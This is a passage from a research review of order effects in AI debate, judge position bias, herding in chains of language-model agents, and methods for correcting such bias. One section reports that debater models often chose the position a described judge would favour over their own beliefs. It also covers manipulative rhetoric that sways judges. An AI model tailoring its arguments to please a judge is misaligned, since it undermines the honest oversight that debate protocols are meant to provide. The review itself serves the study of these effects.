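Swapping the speeches in a debate is harder because some are replies to others. In their 2024 experiments, Akbir Khan and colleagues had both debaters write each round at the same time. Neither speech in a round was a reply to the other, so the researchers could reverse their order for the judge. That same year, Kenton and colleagues compared this format with sequential turns and found no significant difference.

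Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, made the same comparison on questions without an agreed answer. They began with 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity, and kept the 145 on which all their models gave stable answers. Four models, o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, debated one another, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged every debate. Each side made three speeches of up to about 200 words.

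Each of the six model pairings produced 290 sequential debates. If speaking order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of them and would rarely win more than 162. The second speaker won significantly more often than chance in every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

However, the model that spoke first had also chosen which position to defend. Before choosing, it read a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to clash with the model's own beliefs. Models often chose the position that the described judge would favor over the one that matched their own beliefs. The description was fictitious, and the actual judge had instructions to be objective and no assigned personality. The second debater took the remaining position, which was often the one that matched the first debater's beliefs.

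The second speaker may therefore have won because it had the easier side. On average, the judge chose the same position in 86% of the sequential debates on a given question, so the position seems to have mattered much more than which model defended it or the order in which they spoke. All four models were also more persuasive when they argued for what they had said they believed.

Suppose the opener takes the less popular position in 70% of debates, and the judge picks the more popular position 80% of the time regardless of speaking order. The second speaker then wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%, of debates. That would be 180 wins in 290 debates, far more than chance would produce, even though speaking order has no effect in this example.

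Carro and colleagues tried to balance the design by running each debate again with the other model choosing a position and opening. Each model therefore opens equally often, but this doesn't ensure that each position comes first equally often. If both models choose the same position when they open, that position comes first both times.

If the two models instead choose opposite positions, the debates form a proper swap, in which each model defends the same position once as the first speaker and once as the second. Counting only these debates would show whether the second speaker still has an advantage when it no longer tends to get the easier side. The data are public, so anyone could do this without running new debates.

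The experiment could not show whether the second speaker's success makes verdicts worse, because the questions had no agreed answers to check the verdicts against. It would count a win the same way whether the second speaker's reply exposed a bad argument or merely sounded conclusive.

### The first speaker in a detective story

The side that spoke first did better in an experiment with human judges and known answers. Liu and colleagues had 369 people each read one debate about a detective story. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each gave an account of the facts, then an argument, then a rebuttal. Participants did not see the original story and earned a small bonus for finding the culprit. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Among the 72 people whose debate contained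 no manipulative rhetoric, the figures were 75% and 32%.

Liu and colleagues used only four stories and never changed the speaking order within a story. The side accusing the culprit spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. This prevents a general preference for first speakers from raising or lowering overall accuracy, but it doesn't separate the effect of order from differences between the stories. People might have done better on the first two because those debates were easier.

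The published data allow a closer look:

| Story | Culprit's accuser speaks | Website readers | People judging debates | Model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | First | 84% | 72% | 51% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | First | 53% | 66% | 34% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Second | 58% | 29% | 56% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Second | 86% | 51% | 71% |

The third column gives the culprit's share of the guilty votes cast against the two suspects in the debate. The voters were readers of a mystery website who had the full stories. The fourth column gives the accuracy of the 242 participants whose written explanations Liu and colleagues analysed. The last gives the accuracy of six language models that the researchers used to screen the debates.

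Participants did best on the two stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first. If order had no effect and the stories differed only in difficulty, the two easiest would both be in that group by chance one time in six. Liu and colleagues report a probability below one in a thousand, but their calculation treats the 369 verdicts as independent. The calculation shows that people did better on one pair of stories than on the other, but it doesn't establish the cause.

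The website votes are some evidence that differences in the mysteries' difficulty don't explain the result, since each pair contains one story that readers found easy and one that they found hard. But a debate contains only the facts that the researchers selected for each side. In *The Diamond Necklace*, the thief's pointed heels left marks in the carpet. Participants who based their verdict on physical evidence were right 29 times out of 34, compared with 4 out of 16 for the others. Participants rarely mentioned physical evidence when judging the two stories where the culprit's accuser spoke second, perhaps because those debates lacked such a good clue.

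The model judges' results complicate this explanation. The models read the same debates, but they were right 43% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 63% when it spoke second, almost the reverse of the human results. Overall, they chose the first speaker in 162 of 408 verdicts (40%), whereas people chose the first speaker 61% of the time. If the case against the culprit had simply been stronger in the first two stories, both people and models should have done better on them. Either speaking order affects people and these models in opposite ways, or they find different clues convincing.

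The models also differed in which speaker they favored. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second speaker in 50 of the 68 debates, which fits its strong preference for the second summary in *BayesJudge*, while Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the first speaker in 41. These counts are not a fair sample of how the models judge, because Liu and colleagues kept or rejected manipulated debates partly based on these models' verdicts. In the four debates without manipulation, which did not go through that filter, the models were also right more often when the culprit's accuser spoke second (8 of 12 verdicts) than when it spoke first (5 of 12).

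### An anchor made of words

Liu and colleagues tested anchoring separately from speaking order. They had one side return to a chosen reason in both its argument and its rebuttal, and treat it as the standard the judge should use to weigh everything else. Each side did this in some versions of every story, so differences between stories matter much less in this test.

The anchoring rhetoric moved verdicts an estimated 9.2 percentage points towards the side that used it. Only 74 people read such a debate, and the effect is not statistically significant by itself (95% confidence interval −2.4 to 20.4 points). Three other manipulations (logical fallacies, jargon and extra length) had similar estimated effects of 7 to 11 points. Pooling all four gives a statistically significant shift of 8.6 points.

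This suggests that slanted rhetoric works, but not that anchoring is especially effective. Extra length had the largest estimated effect. Ordinary attempts at manipulation would probably have smaller effects, because the researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of the six models in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction.

People also had trouble noticing the rhetoric. In the anchoring debates, 57% reported some bias, but so did 49% of those who read a debate without manipulation. Only 24 of the 74 correctly identified the side using the rhetoric.

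This kind of anchor differs from the advantage of speaking first because either side can create one, whatever the speaking order, by repeatedly returning to a chosen fact. Randomising the order would not remove it, and a debater could learn the tactic in training.

### The judge's own first guess

A judge may have an answer in mind before either side has spoken. Carro and colleagues recorded such answers in a 2026 study using claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Participants chose between two statements and rated their confidence. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Another group questioned a single model that argued for one of the statements, sometimes the false one.

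| Format | People | Right before | Right after | Switched to the right answer | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Single advocate | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

Debate helped, but most people kept their first answer. Of the 38 who were right at the start, 34 stayed right, and of the 54 who were wrong, 35 stayed wrong.

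Not all of this is anchoring, because people guess for reasons, and those reasons still influence them when they read the arguments. Someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed will doubt a debater who mentions Concorde, whether or not anyone asked them to guess first. The same problem arose with the first ballot on a jury.

Many people also changed their answer after writing down an initial guess. With a single advocate, 42.5% switched, compared with 25% after a debate, possibly because a debate gives every reader a competent defence of the answer they already favour.

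To test whether the guess itself acts as an anchor, researchers would need a group that read the debate without guessing first, and Carro and colleagues describe no such group. Engel and colleagues' courtroom experiment did include a group that was not asked for a provisional verdict, and they found that asking for one made no measurable difference.

A third group in the 2026 study comes a little closer to testing whether a recorded guess anchors the judge. These 89 people read a debate and then judged a related claim that they had not yet answered. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as the people who judged the debated claim again. If a recorded guess were a strong anchor, the people with a new claim might have done better. But they had also learned less about that claim from the debate, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

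Model judges were usually more accurate at the start and improved less. Without any assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% correct to 90.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 92.9% to 96.0%, which could be chance. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could also be chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, a drop too large to be chance and clearly not caused by keeping its first answers.

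Carro and colleagues also gave some model judges a true or false belief about the general topic. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a true belief went from 91.4% accuracy to 93.4% after the debates. Those with a false belief fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, so the same debates moved the two groups slightly further apart. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

These results provide little evidence about anchoring, because the prompt instructed each judge to answer from its assigned perspective and to revise that perspective only if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its perspective may just have been following the instruction to answer from it.

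A strong prior opinion also limits how much speaking order can affect a judge's verdict, for the same reason that a large gap in quality between two answers does. A judge that is already 98% sure is much less likely than an undecided judge to change its verdict because one side spoke last. Experiments on questions that the judge can already answer will therefore tend to find small order effects, but oversight by debate is meant for questions that the judge can't already answer.

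### Why the results disagree

Carro and colleagues found in 2025 that the second speaker had an advantage, while Liu and colleagues found that the first speaker did. The experiments differ in at least three ways that could explain the conflicting results.

The most obvious difference is the judge. People favoured the first speaker in Liu's debates, while the model judges favoured the second. The only judge in the 2025 study was Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its successor, Claude Haiku 4.5, has a very strong preference for text that comes second, even when it compares two summaries and neither replies to the other. If Claude 3.5 Haiku shared this preference, ordinary position bias could have produced much of the second speaker's advantage. *BayesJudge* did not test the older model, so this is a guess, but it would be easy to check.

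The second speakers also had different opportunities. Carro's could attack a speech they had just read and then finish with a claim that nobody could answer. Liu's could do little of either, because the researchers generated the speeches from fixed plans in which both rebuttals answered the accusation the opponent had made in the previous stage. The side that spoke last did not respond to the other side's rebuttal and could not introduce new evidence, so speaking last gave it no extra reply. The theories of debate in which the second mover does well don't predict an advantage here, because they all depend on that reply.

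Finally, speaking order was confounded with the choice of position in Carro's study and with the story in Liu's. In each study, the confounding factor could have produced the whole effect.

The finding that model judges favour the second speaker seems more likely to replicate, at least for some models, than the finding that people favour the first, because it agrees with independent evidence about position bias. The finding about people comes from four stories and conflicts with most of the courtroom experiments, in which later evidence had more influence. However, Liu's participants could reopen earlier speeches, unlike those in Engel's main experiment, and this might have weakened the advantage of coming last.

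### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would use a few hundred questions with known answers and vary the speaking order within each question. A coin toss would decide which model defends the truth, so that no debater chooses its own side. Each question would then need four transcripts:

| How the debaters write | Side that comes first | What the judge's verdicts measure |
|---|---|---|
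| Simultaneously | True | Position bias, because the two transcripts contain the same speeches |
| Simultaneously | False | |
| In turn | True | Position bias and the value of replying, combined |
| In turn | False | |

Suppose the side presented second wins 56% of simultaneous debates and 63% of turn-based ones. Position bias then accounts for six of the 13 percentage points above 50%, and the chance to reply accounts for the other seven.

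Accuracy needs a separate calculation, because a reply may help an honest debater more than a dishonest one. Imagine these results:

| How the debaters write | True side wins when second | True side wins when first | Second place wins | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneously | 70% | 58% | 56% | 64% |
| In turn | 80% | 54% | 63% | 67% |

When the speakers take turns in this experiment, the second has a larger advantage, but the judge is right more often. Win rates by position alone, the only results available in the experiment on moral questions, would have made taking turns look like the worse format.

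People and several models should judge the same transcripts. Each person should see only one of the four versions of a question, while a model can judge all four. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference as small as 56% versus 63%, the experiment would need about 770 human verdicts for each way of writing, or roughly 1,500 in total. Liu and colleagues had a quarter of that. The number of questions is just as important, because more readers of the same four stories in the same order would not have made the stories more comparable.

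The same experiment could test whether making a first guess anchors the final answer. A random half of the people would give an answer before reading the debate, and the other half would not. If there is an anchoring effect, the final answers of those who guessed should stay closer to what people believe before any debate. With models, researchers can ask for the first answer in a separate conversation, which shows them what the model would have said without putting that answer in the prompt when it judges.

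Part of this work needs no new debates, because Liu and colleagues have released all 68 of theirs. Neither side's speeches depend on having gone first, so someone could reverse the two sides at each stage and show the reordered debates to new readers. If the first speaker still wins about 61% of the time, speaking order matters. If the side accusing the culprit keeps doing well in *The Diamond Necklace* and badly in *The Missing Briefcase*, the stories were responsible for the first speaker's apparent advantage.

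## Experiments on long chains of models

Debates and panels rarely involve more than a dozen models, so an early answer can sway only a few later ones. In a chain of hundreds, a small early lead has much more time to grow. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured this growth in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* by having 168,480 AI agents recommend songs. Each agent was a fresh run of a language model that took one turn in a sequence.

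### The song experiment and its human original

The design copies Music Lab, an online experiment that Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006. Participants could listen to any of 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Eight groups, or "worlds", ran in parallel, and participants saw how often earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song. A ninth world showed no counts. All the worlds offered the same songs and started with zero downloads, but different songs became hits in different worlds. The hits differed more between worlds in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads.

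Hashemi and colleagues repeated this with 13 models. They generated 48 new songs, so that none could have been in a model's training data, and used only the titles and lyrics. They gave each agent an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. The agent picked four titles, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

| Condition | What each agent saw | Runs per model | Agents per run |
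|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Titles in random order | 1 | 1,440 |
| Counts | Titles in random order, with earlier recommendations counted | 8 | 720 |
| Counts and ranking | The same counts, with the most recommended titles first | 8 | 720 |

### Two measures of herding

The first measure, divergence, is the distance between the songs' shares of recommendations in a run and their shares in the independent run. For each song, the researchers multiply its share in the run by the logarithm of that share divided by its independent share, and then add up the results. (They also add half a recommendation to every song, so that no share is zero.)

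Suppose there are only two songs, and independent agents give 60% of their recommendations to A and 40% to B. If a run with counts produced the same shares, the divergence would be zero. In one such run, A gets 90%, and the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.23. In a second run, B gets 80%, and the divergence is 0.33.

The second measure, unpredictability, is the average difference in a song's share between two parallel runs, which is 70 percentage points in this example. If A had taken 90% in both runs, the divergence would still be 0.23 but the unpredictability would be zero. The counts would have exaggerated a taste the agents already had, and it wouldn't have mattered who came first. Unpredictability is therefore the better sign of an order effect.

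### What the agents did with the counts

All 13 models diverged from their independent choices when they saw counts. On average, they diverged about nine times as much as the people in Music Lab when the list was in random order, and about four times as much when it was ranked. The gap narrowed because ranking more than tripled people's divergence but raised the models' by about two thirds. People tend to choose from the top of a list even when its order is random, but most of the models showed very little of this tendency.

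Unpredictability can be understood as the share of recommendations that would have to move to other songs for two parallel runs to match. For the eight models that answer without first reasoning at length, this share was 70% with ranked counts and 7% without counts. For the five reasoning models, it was about 37% with ranked counts, slightly above the human level.

Reasoning models also diverged less, except for GPT-5 nano. They were mostly the more capable models too, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of capability. Across all 13 models, divergence was negatively correlated with scores on a general index of ability (−0.85 in the ranked condition). The strongest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the models of late 2026 may well herd less on a task this simple.

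To see how much the first agents mattered, Hashemi and colleagues compared two ways of predicting a song's popularity. One used its share in the independent run, and the other its share among the first 30 agents in the same run. The table gives the correlations:

| Population | Counts: independent share | Counts: first 30 | Ranked: independent share | Ranked: first 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
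| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

A high correlation with the first 30 agents doesn't prove influence by itself, because if all the agents have similar tastes, the first 30 will resemble the rest even when no agent sees a count. The researchers don't report this correlation for the independent run. The gap between the two predictors is better evidence of influence. In the ranked runs of the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, the first 30 agents predicted later choices almost perfectly (0.998), while independent taste hardly predicted popularity (0.118).

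### Whether the chains recovered

To test whether songs lose undeserved early leads, Hashemi and colleagues split each run in half and checked whether choices in the second half matched the independent ranking better than those in the first. Among people, the match improved in 15 of 16 worlds. Their average correlation with the independent ranking rose from 0.63 to 0.77 with counts alone, and from about 0.58 to 0.66 with ranking. Among models, the changes went in both directions and averaged close to zero in the ranked condition.

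An average near zero can mean that a chain moved away from the agents' own tastes early and stayed there, or that it never moved far and had little to correct. The second may be true of GPT-5, whose popular songs were mostly the ones it liked independently. Because a song has no correct answer, the test measures a return to the agents' own tastes and can't show that people fixed errors while models didn't.

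Other differences between the two experiments also make the human comparison rough. People heard music, while the agents had to choose from titles before reading any lyrics. Titles reveal so little about songs that the count may have been the most useful information on the list. People could sample as many songs as they liked, but the agents had to pick exactly four and could recommend only those. A song could therefore fall behind because no agent opened it, even if every agent independently judged what it read. When the researchers let agents open 12 songs, average divergence in the ranked condition fell from 1.19 to 0.75, so the four-song limit probably accounts for part of the effect.

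The agents also saw counts without reasons, whereas panel members usually give reasons. Each chain consisted of a single model with different invented personalities, so the experiment doesn't show how a chain of different models would behave.

### Cascades and plain imitation

The chains resemble the information cascades of the mathematical model in that a few early choices largely determined the outcome. But the cascade model also requires each agent to have its own evidence and to infer something about other agents' evidence from their earlier choices. The song experiment doesn't test for that. Popularity came up in every log of one model's written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's, but an agent can mention popularity without inferring anything from it.

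Imitation without inference produces much the same pattern, as in an urn that starts with one red and one blue ball. Each time a ball is drawn at random, it is returned with another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles, but at a different level in each run, and every level from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Two urns end up 33 percentage points apart on average, and the first few draws have the most influence on where each one settles.

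*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) provides evidence that such a rule can be enough. Agents on a simulated social network decided whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. The researchers measured how a single agent responded to different numbers of sharers and contacts, and put those responses into a standard theory of spreading on networks. The theory then predicted how far posts spread in the full simulation, including how many initial sharers it took to set off a wave of sharing. The prediction used no information about what the agents believed the others knew. This doesn't rule out inference, because a rational agent would also respond to each count in some fixed way.

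Models behave differently when researchers give them explicit private evidence. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic experiments on herding among investors and found that models relied mainly on their private information, though some variations of the set-up led them to herd. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), the models followed their own signal 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the finance professionals in the original study. Cascades appeared in at most 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the humans'. So the song results don't show that models generally defer more than people do.

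Models seem to defer more when their evidence is weaker. In *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025), nine models each received one clue and the opinions of one to three advisers, and the clue was as reliable as each adviser. When clues and advisers were right 67% or 70% of the time, the models gave both less weight than Bayes' rule requires. When they were right only 55% of the time, the models gave their own clue a weight of 0.81 and the advisers more than 1.55, where 1 is the weight Bayes' rule requires.

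With those last weights, a model whose clue contradicts a single adviser would follow the adviser instead of being undecided. If every model in a chain did this, the chain would be exactly as accurate as its first member. The experiment didn't test a real chain, though. Its prompts described the advisers as independently accurate, so the models never had to account for the possibility that a later vote only repeated an earlier one.

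The random-answer test for anchoring could also distinguish inference from imitation in the song experiment. If agents were told that the counts were random, only imitators should keep picking the songs with the highest counts.

### A threshold for conformity

If imitation is what drives these chains, its strength should determine whether a small lead fades or takes over. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, derives such a threshold from a physical model of magnets. In each round, every model chooses one of two options after reading the others' previous choices. Let *m* be the share choosing the first option minus the share choosing the second. In a large group of identical models, its value in the next round is

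*m*(*t* + 1) = tanh[(λ*z* *m*(*t*) + *h*) / *T*]

Here λ is the pull of each other model's choice, *z* is the number of other models that each model reads, *h* is a model's own lean, and *T* is the randomness of its replies. Tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, and it almost equals its input when the input is small. If the models have no lean of their own (*h* = 0), each round therefore multiplies a small lead by about λ*z*/*T*. The lead shrinks if this factor is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

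Suppose 52.5% of the models would choose the first option on their own. With a factor of 0.5, the group settles at about 55%. With a factor of 1.5, it settles at 94%, although no individual model has more than a slight preference.

Okawa tested this mostly with groups of 3 to 11 models, where the formula predicts a gradual rise instead of a sharp threshold. The models chose between two meaningless symbols, or decided whether Jane or John should get a task. As predicted, groups settled on a shared bias more readily when their replies were less random, and less readily when they mixed different models. The song experiment was consistent with this, since reducing the randomness slightly increased divergence in seven of the eight models without extended reasoning.

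But low randomness can produce agreement without conformity. If λ is zero, the formula reduces to tanh(*h*/*T*), which approaches 1 as *T* falls, because copies of one model with a slight preference all make the same choice. Okawa also estimated λ from how choices changed between rounds. It was positive for DeepSeek and the Llama models but negative for the GPT models, whose agreement at low randomness may therefore come mostly from a shared preference. All the models in a group answered simultaneously, so speaking order had no effect. For a chain, the formula suggests only that the same preference could stay small or become dominant, depending on how strongly each agent responds to the choices it sees.

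### Chains that make decisions

Developers often give each model in a chain a different job, and let the last one decide. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, tested this on 5,760 invented loan applications. A regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate, all played by the same model, each read the application and everything the earlier roles had written. Changing only the order of the roles changed how many loans the chain approved:

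| Model | Orders tried | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% |

The researchers also give a range of only 14 points for the 70B models, without explaining the difference. Either way, order mattered.

Bajaj and colleagues' explanation is less well supported. They argue that larger models approve whatever the first role decides. Their evidence is that these models agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected under 0.1% of errors, compared with roughly 90% and 20% for small ones. However, they never define what counts as correcting an error. Four copies of one model reading the same application may also agree because each reaches the same view on its own, so the agreement doesn't prove deference.

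The figures are also hard to reconcile. The first role sees only the application, so its decisions can't depend on who comes later. If the others almost always agree with it, the 22-point range for Llama 70B must reflect differences between the roles' own judgments. Yet the researchers say the roles' approval rates are much closer when each acts alone. The ranges in the table are stronger evidence. They are narrower for the larger models, which fits the song experiment better than the claim that larger models herd more.

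A later model may also pass on an error because it cannot check it. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), each model in a financial-analysis pipeline received only its predecessor's text, without the source documents. Errors survived 60.7% of the time with no verification and 58.4% of the time with a check at the end. By then, earlier models had rewritten the checkable facts as general narrative, so a reviewer with no tendency to conform would have had the same problem. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) traces most unrecoverable failures to a flawed plan by the first model. Deference and missing information could explain this equally well.

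*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) studied small debates and models reviewing their own work, using questions with known answers, which make error correction easier to measure. When a model changed an answer, the new one was wrong 53% to 94% of the time. Most of these wrong answers replaced other wrong answers, so the changes did not necessarily lower accuracy. For GPT-4.1 on competition mathematics, 84% of the changed answers were wrong, yet accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2% over the debate. The paper reports that fewer than 2% of changes started from a correct answer, although this is hard to reconcile with the smallest model's drop in accuracy from 42% to 33%.

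*Correction and Corruption* (2026) proposes a clearer measure that separately counts how many wrong answers an added step corrects and how many right answers it spoils. In one example, reversing the models' roles led to 263 corrections and 10 spoiled answers, and raised accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%. These figures imply 500 questions, 327 of them wrong at first, so the added step corrected 80% of the wrong answers and spoiled 6% of the right ones. If the later model had simply accepted the earlier one's answers, both rates would have been zero.

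## Trials of protocols meant to reduce order effects

Reversing the roles in a chain of models changes what the later models write, so every new order needs a new run. Order effects are easier to correct when a judge compares two finished answers, because the answers stay the same whichever the judge reads first.

### Reading both orders

Averaging a judge's choices over both orders scores two equally good answers level, so neither gains from its place. But when the judge prefers one answer, the average understates that preference. Suppose an unbiased judge would choose answer A over answer B 75% of the time, which means odds of 3 to 1. The actual judge triples the odds of whichever answer comes first, so it chooses A 90% of the time when A comes first and 50% of the time when A comes second. The average is 70%. A stronger bias would lower it further. If first place multiplied the odds by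 nine, the average would be only 61%.

Taking the geometric mean of the judge's odds from the two orders removes the order bias. The judge's odds for A were 9 to 1 in one order and 1 to 1 in the other, so the corrected odds are √(9 × 1) to 1, or 3 to 1. This works only if the judge reports probabilities or gives enough repeated verdicts to estimate them.

Another rule is to ask for one verdict in each order and declare a winner only if the two match. In the example, both verdicts favour A in 45% of comparisons and B in 5%, and the other 50% are ties. An unbiased judge asked twice would also give matching verdicts for A nine times as often as for B, but only 37.5% of its comparisons would be ties. Assuming that the two verdicts vary independently, the rule therefore removes the bias from the comparisons that have a winner, but it produces more ties.

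*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) describes a standard test in which a judge sees each pair of answers in both orders and gets credit only if it is right both times. A judge that always picks the first answer scores zero, although it would be right half the time in ordinary use. If one answer is correct and the verdict flips when the answers are swapped, exactly one of the two verdicts is right. A flip therefore doesn't show that swapping the answers made the judge less accurate, as *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out.

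Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the order of the answers stays the same. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested two judges by repeating each comparison ten times with the answers in a fixed order. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict all ten times on 92.5% of prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 82% of prompts with the answers in one order and 76% in the other.

Judging two answers in both orders doubles the number of readings. Three answers have six possible orders, though three of those are enough to put each answer in every position once. *Will the Judge Flip?* suggests a way to avoid some of the extra readings. It trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of four judges during a single reading, and these were better at predicting which verdicts would flip than methods that did not use that activity. A developer with access to the judge's internals could then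 run a second reading only where a flip looks likely.

The speeches in a sequential debate can't be reordered after the fact, because later speeches reply to earlier ones. Say Alice argues that a software change is safe because all the tests pass, and Bob replies that none of the tests covers the new payment code. If Bob's reply is moved first, it answers a claim the judge hasn't read yet, and Alice seems to ignore his objection. Giving Bob the opening speech therefore requires a new debate, with new speeches from both sides. Running both debates gives each side the last word once, but takes twice as many speeches and judgments.

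### Estimating the bias and subtracting it

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, measure position bias across many comparisons and remove it from the ranking. From each judge's verdicts they estimate a quality score *s* for every model that writes answers, and a number *b* for the judge's own position bias. The probability *p* that the judge prefers model A's answer to model B's is then

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub> ± *b*

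with a plus sign if A's answer comes first and a minus sign if it comes second. In the example above, *b* is log 3. A program finds the scores and biases that best fit all the verdicts, and the scores alone decide the ranking.

The method doesn't require every pair to appear in both orders. Suppose a judge compares A with B, B with C, and C with A, always seeing the first-named model's answer first, and each time prefers that answer with odds of 2 to 1. A can't be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, so the preference must be position bias, and *b* is log 2. Some designs, however, make it impossible to separate bias from quality. If a company compares two new models with two old ones and always puts the new model's answer first, a run of wins could mean that the new models are better or that the judge favors whichever answer comes first, and more data of the same kind would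 not show which.

Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three benchmarks with human preferences, showing every pair in both orders. They then tested five order-sensitive judges on data in which only 5% of the comparisons were swapped. A ranking that pooled the verdicts without regard to order became markedly worse at predicting human choices. A ranking that corrected for order stayed stable, even after they added eight artificial judges that chose only by position.

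The correction gives each judge a single number, *b*, for position bias, which assumes that the bias is the same across all tasks. This would be wrong for a judge that favours the first answer in mathematics and the second in creative writing, and Cai and colleagues list richer models of position as future work. The correction is also designed for rankings. A panel facing a single decision could use the judge's *b* from earlier data to adjust the odds, but it would still have only one noisy verdict. Removing position bias also doesn't make a judge agree with people, so DIAL uses a smaller set of human comparisons to adjust the scores as well.

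### Scoring guides and trained judges

Five options in a scoring guide can be ordered 120 ways, so a single swap can't cover them all. Xu and colleagues tested such guides with ten orders that balanced the scores' positions, ten random orders, and ten readings of the usual order, to find out whether any benefit came from changing the order or just from repeated reading.

Changing the order helped much more than repeating the usual one. On short stories and news summaries with human ratings, judges agreed with people significantly better using balanced orders than using repeated readings of the usual order in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and never significantly worse. The gain was largest for strongly biased judges. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement from ten, and five gave 87%, while ten readings in the usual order gave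 8%.

Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options left 99% of the bias in place, and telling it to check each option step by step left 92%. The most effective prompt gave the judge two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, and left 66%.

When a judge scores several criteria at once, such as coherence and fluency, their order also affects the scores. Xu and colleagues found a significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, the largest of which moved a criterion's average score by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Shuffling the score options doesn't address this, so a developer also has to shuffle the criteria or ask about them one at a time.

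Training could make the extra readings unnecessary. *FairJudge* (2026) rewards a judge for verdicts that stay stable across evaluation settings, and treats the order, length and formatting of answers as irrelevant to the verdict. This training requires access to the model's weights and a separate reward for accuracy.

### Removing the names

In a typical discussion among models, the program shows each one its own previous answer, labelled as its own, followed by the answers of "other agents". Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, removed these labels. They ran discussions among five copies of the same model, in which each copy read one other copy's answer. When the two disagreed, they measured how often a copy switched to the other's answer and how often it kept its own.

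In their mathematical model, a copy starts with some amount of belief in each possible answer. Reading an answer adds *w*<sub>own</sub> to the belief in it if the answer is the copy's own, and *w*<sub>peer</sub> if it is the other copy's. The copy then gives each answer with a probability proportional to its total. For example, if a copy has 3 units of belief in its own answer and 2 in the other's, and the labels lead it to add 1 to its own and 4 to the other's, the totals are 4 and 6. It therefore switches 60% of the time, even though it started with more belief in its own answer. If it added 2.5 to each, it would switch only 45% of the time.

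The switching rate minus the keeping rate is therefore

[(belief in the other's answer − belief in its own) + (*w*<sub>peer</sub> − *w*<sub>own</sub>)] / total belief

The first bracket should average out to zero among copies of the same model, since neither copy is more likely than the other to hold the answer that both find more plausible. If the labels have no effect, the second bracket is zero as well, and copies should switch as often as they stay. On questions about professional medicine, removing the labels brought most models close to that:

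| Model | Switched, with labels | Kept, with labels | Switched, no labels | Kept, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 39% | 39% | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 49% | 41% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 27% | 50% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80% | 19% | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62% | 38% | 51% | 47% |

The labels favoured the other copy's answer in 18 of the 20 combinations of these five models and four sets of questions. Both exceptions involved Mistral. The effect of the labels grew in a second round of discussion.

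The experiment changed the order of the answers as well as the labels, though. A copy's own answer always came first when the answers were labelled, but the program shuffled the two when they weren't. A copy that gave more weight to the last answer it read would therefore favour its peer in the first version and neither side in the second, even if it ignored the labels. This is a serious possibility for the Qwen models, because Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B tends to follow whatever solutions come last. Shuffling the answers while keeping the labels would show how much the labels contribute.

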